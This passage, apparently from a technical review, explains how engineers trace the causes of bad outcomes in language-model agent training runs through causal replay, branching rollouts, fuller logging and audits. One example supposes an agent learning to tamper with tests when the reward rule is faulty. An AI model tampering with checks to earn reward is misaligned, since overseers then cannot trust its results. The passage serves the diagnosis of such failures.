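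Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies the same idea to a single agent's run instead of to training. The software returns to one step, has the model make a new decision, and runs the agent forward many times to measure how often the outcome is still bad. A new decision at an early, irrelevant step also changes everything after it, which can make that step seem important. Shah therefore attributes the bad outcome to the latest step at which a new decision still makes a significant difference.

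An engineer could apply the same rule to runs continued from successive checkpoints, but Shah tested it only on small artificial examples with known causes, so its value for RL runs is unproven.

Two causes can also work together. Suppose tampering develops only if the reward rule is faulty and the tests are badly written. Correcting either prevents it, so an engineer who tests them separately would hold each fully responsible. Shah handles such cases by measuring each cause's effect alongside different sets of the other causes and averaging the results. In a test where two steps were jointly to blame, this gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. To do this for the reward rule and the tests, the engineer would need continuations for all four combinations.

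Branching takes fewer resources within a single rollout. Li, Wang and colleagues use it during training, with software that restores a coding task to an earlier step, makes the agent take a different action and lets it finish. The difference between the two final rewards serves as the advantage of the original action. With the same hardware and training time, their 14-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for ordinary GRPO. In a smaller test, the benefit disappeared when they made saving, restoring and replaying the environment use four times the resources. They also warn that one pair of continuations cannot prove that an action caused an outcome, because the model's later choices are random.

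### Events that nobody logged

An exact replay may not reveal the cause of a problem. Suppose an overloaded server makes a test exceed its time limit, so a correct program earns a reward of 0. If the log contains only the reward, the replay reproduces the mistaken update, but the engineer cannot tell the timeout from a wrong answer. Similarly, if a model-based grader misreads a solution, the engineer needs the grader's full response, not just its score, to find the mistake. These details take up little space compared with checkpoints, but the developers have to decide to keep them before the run begins.

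The log should include discarded rollouts, or at least their number, their lengths and the reason for discarding them. These rollouts are easy to overlook because the trainer never uses them. But if a staleness filter removes mostly long responses, an engineer who has only the remaining rollouts may wrongly conclude that the policy had started to write shorter ones.

Agents can also change their environment in ways that a log of the model's tokens alone would miss, such as when a command writes a file without printing anything and the agent never opens that file again. DeepSeek's ordered log of sandbox commands lets engineers trace each change in the environment to the command that caused it.

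Other information need not be recorded during the run. An engineer can use the saved tokens and checkpoints to recompute the model's internal activations at any point in a rollout, apart from small differences between the trainer's arithmetic and the inference engine's. Researchers could therefore study a run's activations with methods invented long after it finished.

An audit has similar limits. Xia and colleagues note that a successful audit shows only that the checked steps match the sealed records, not that the whole training history was correct or that the model is good. If the client and the provider agreed to use harmful data and the records list it accurately, every check will pass.
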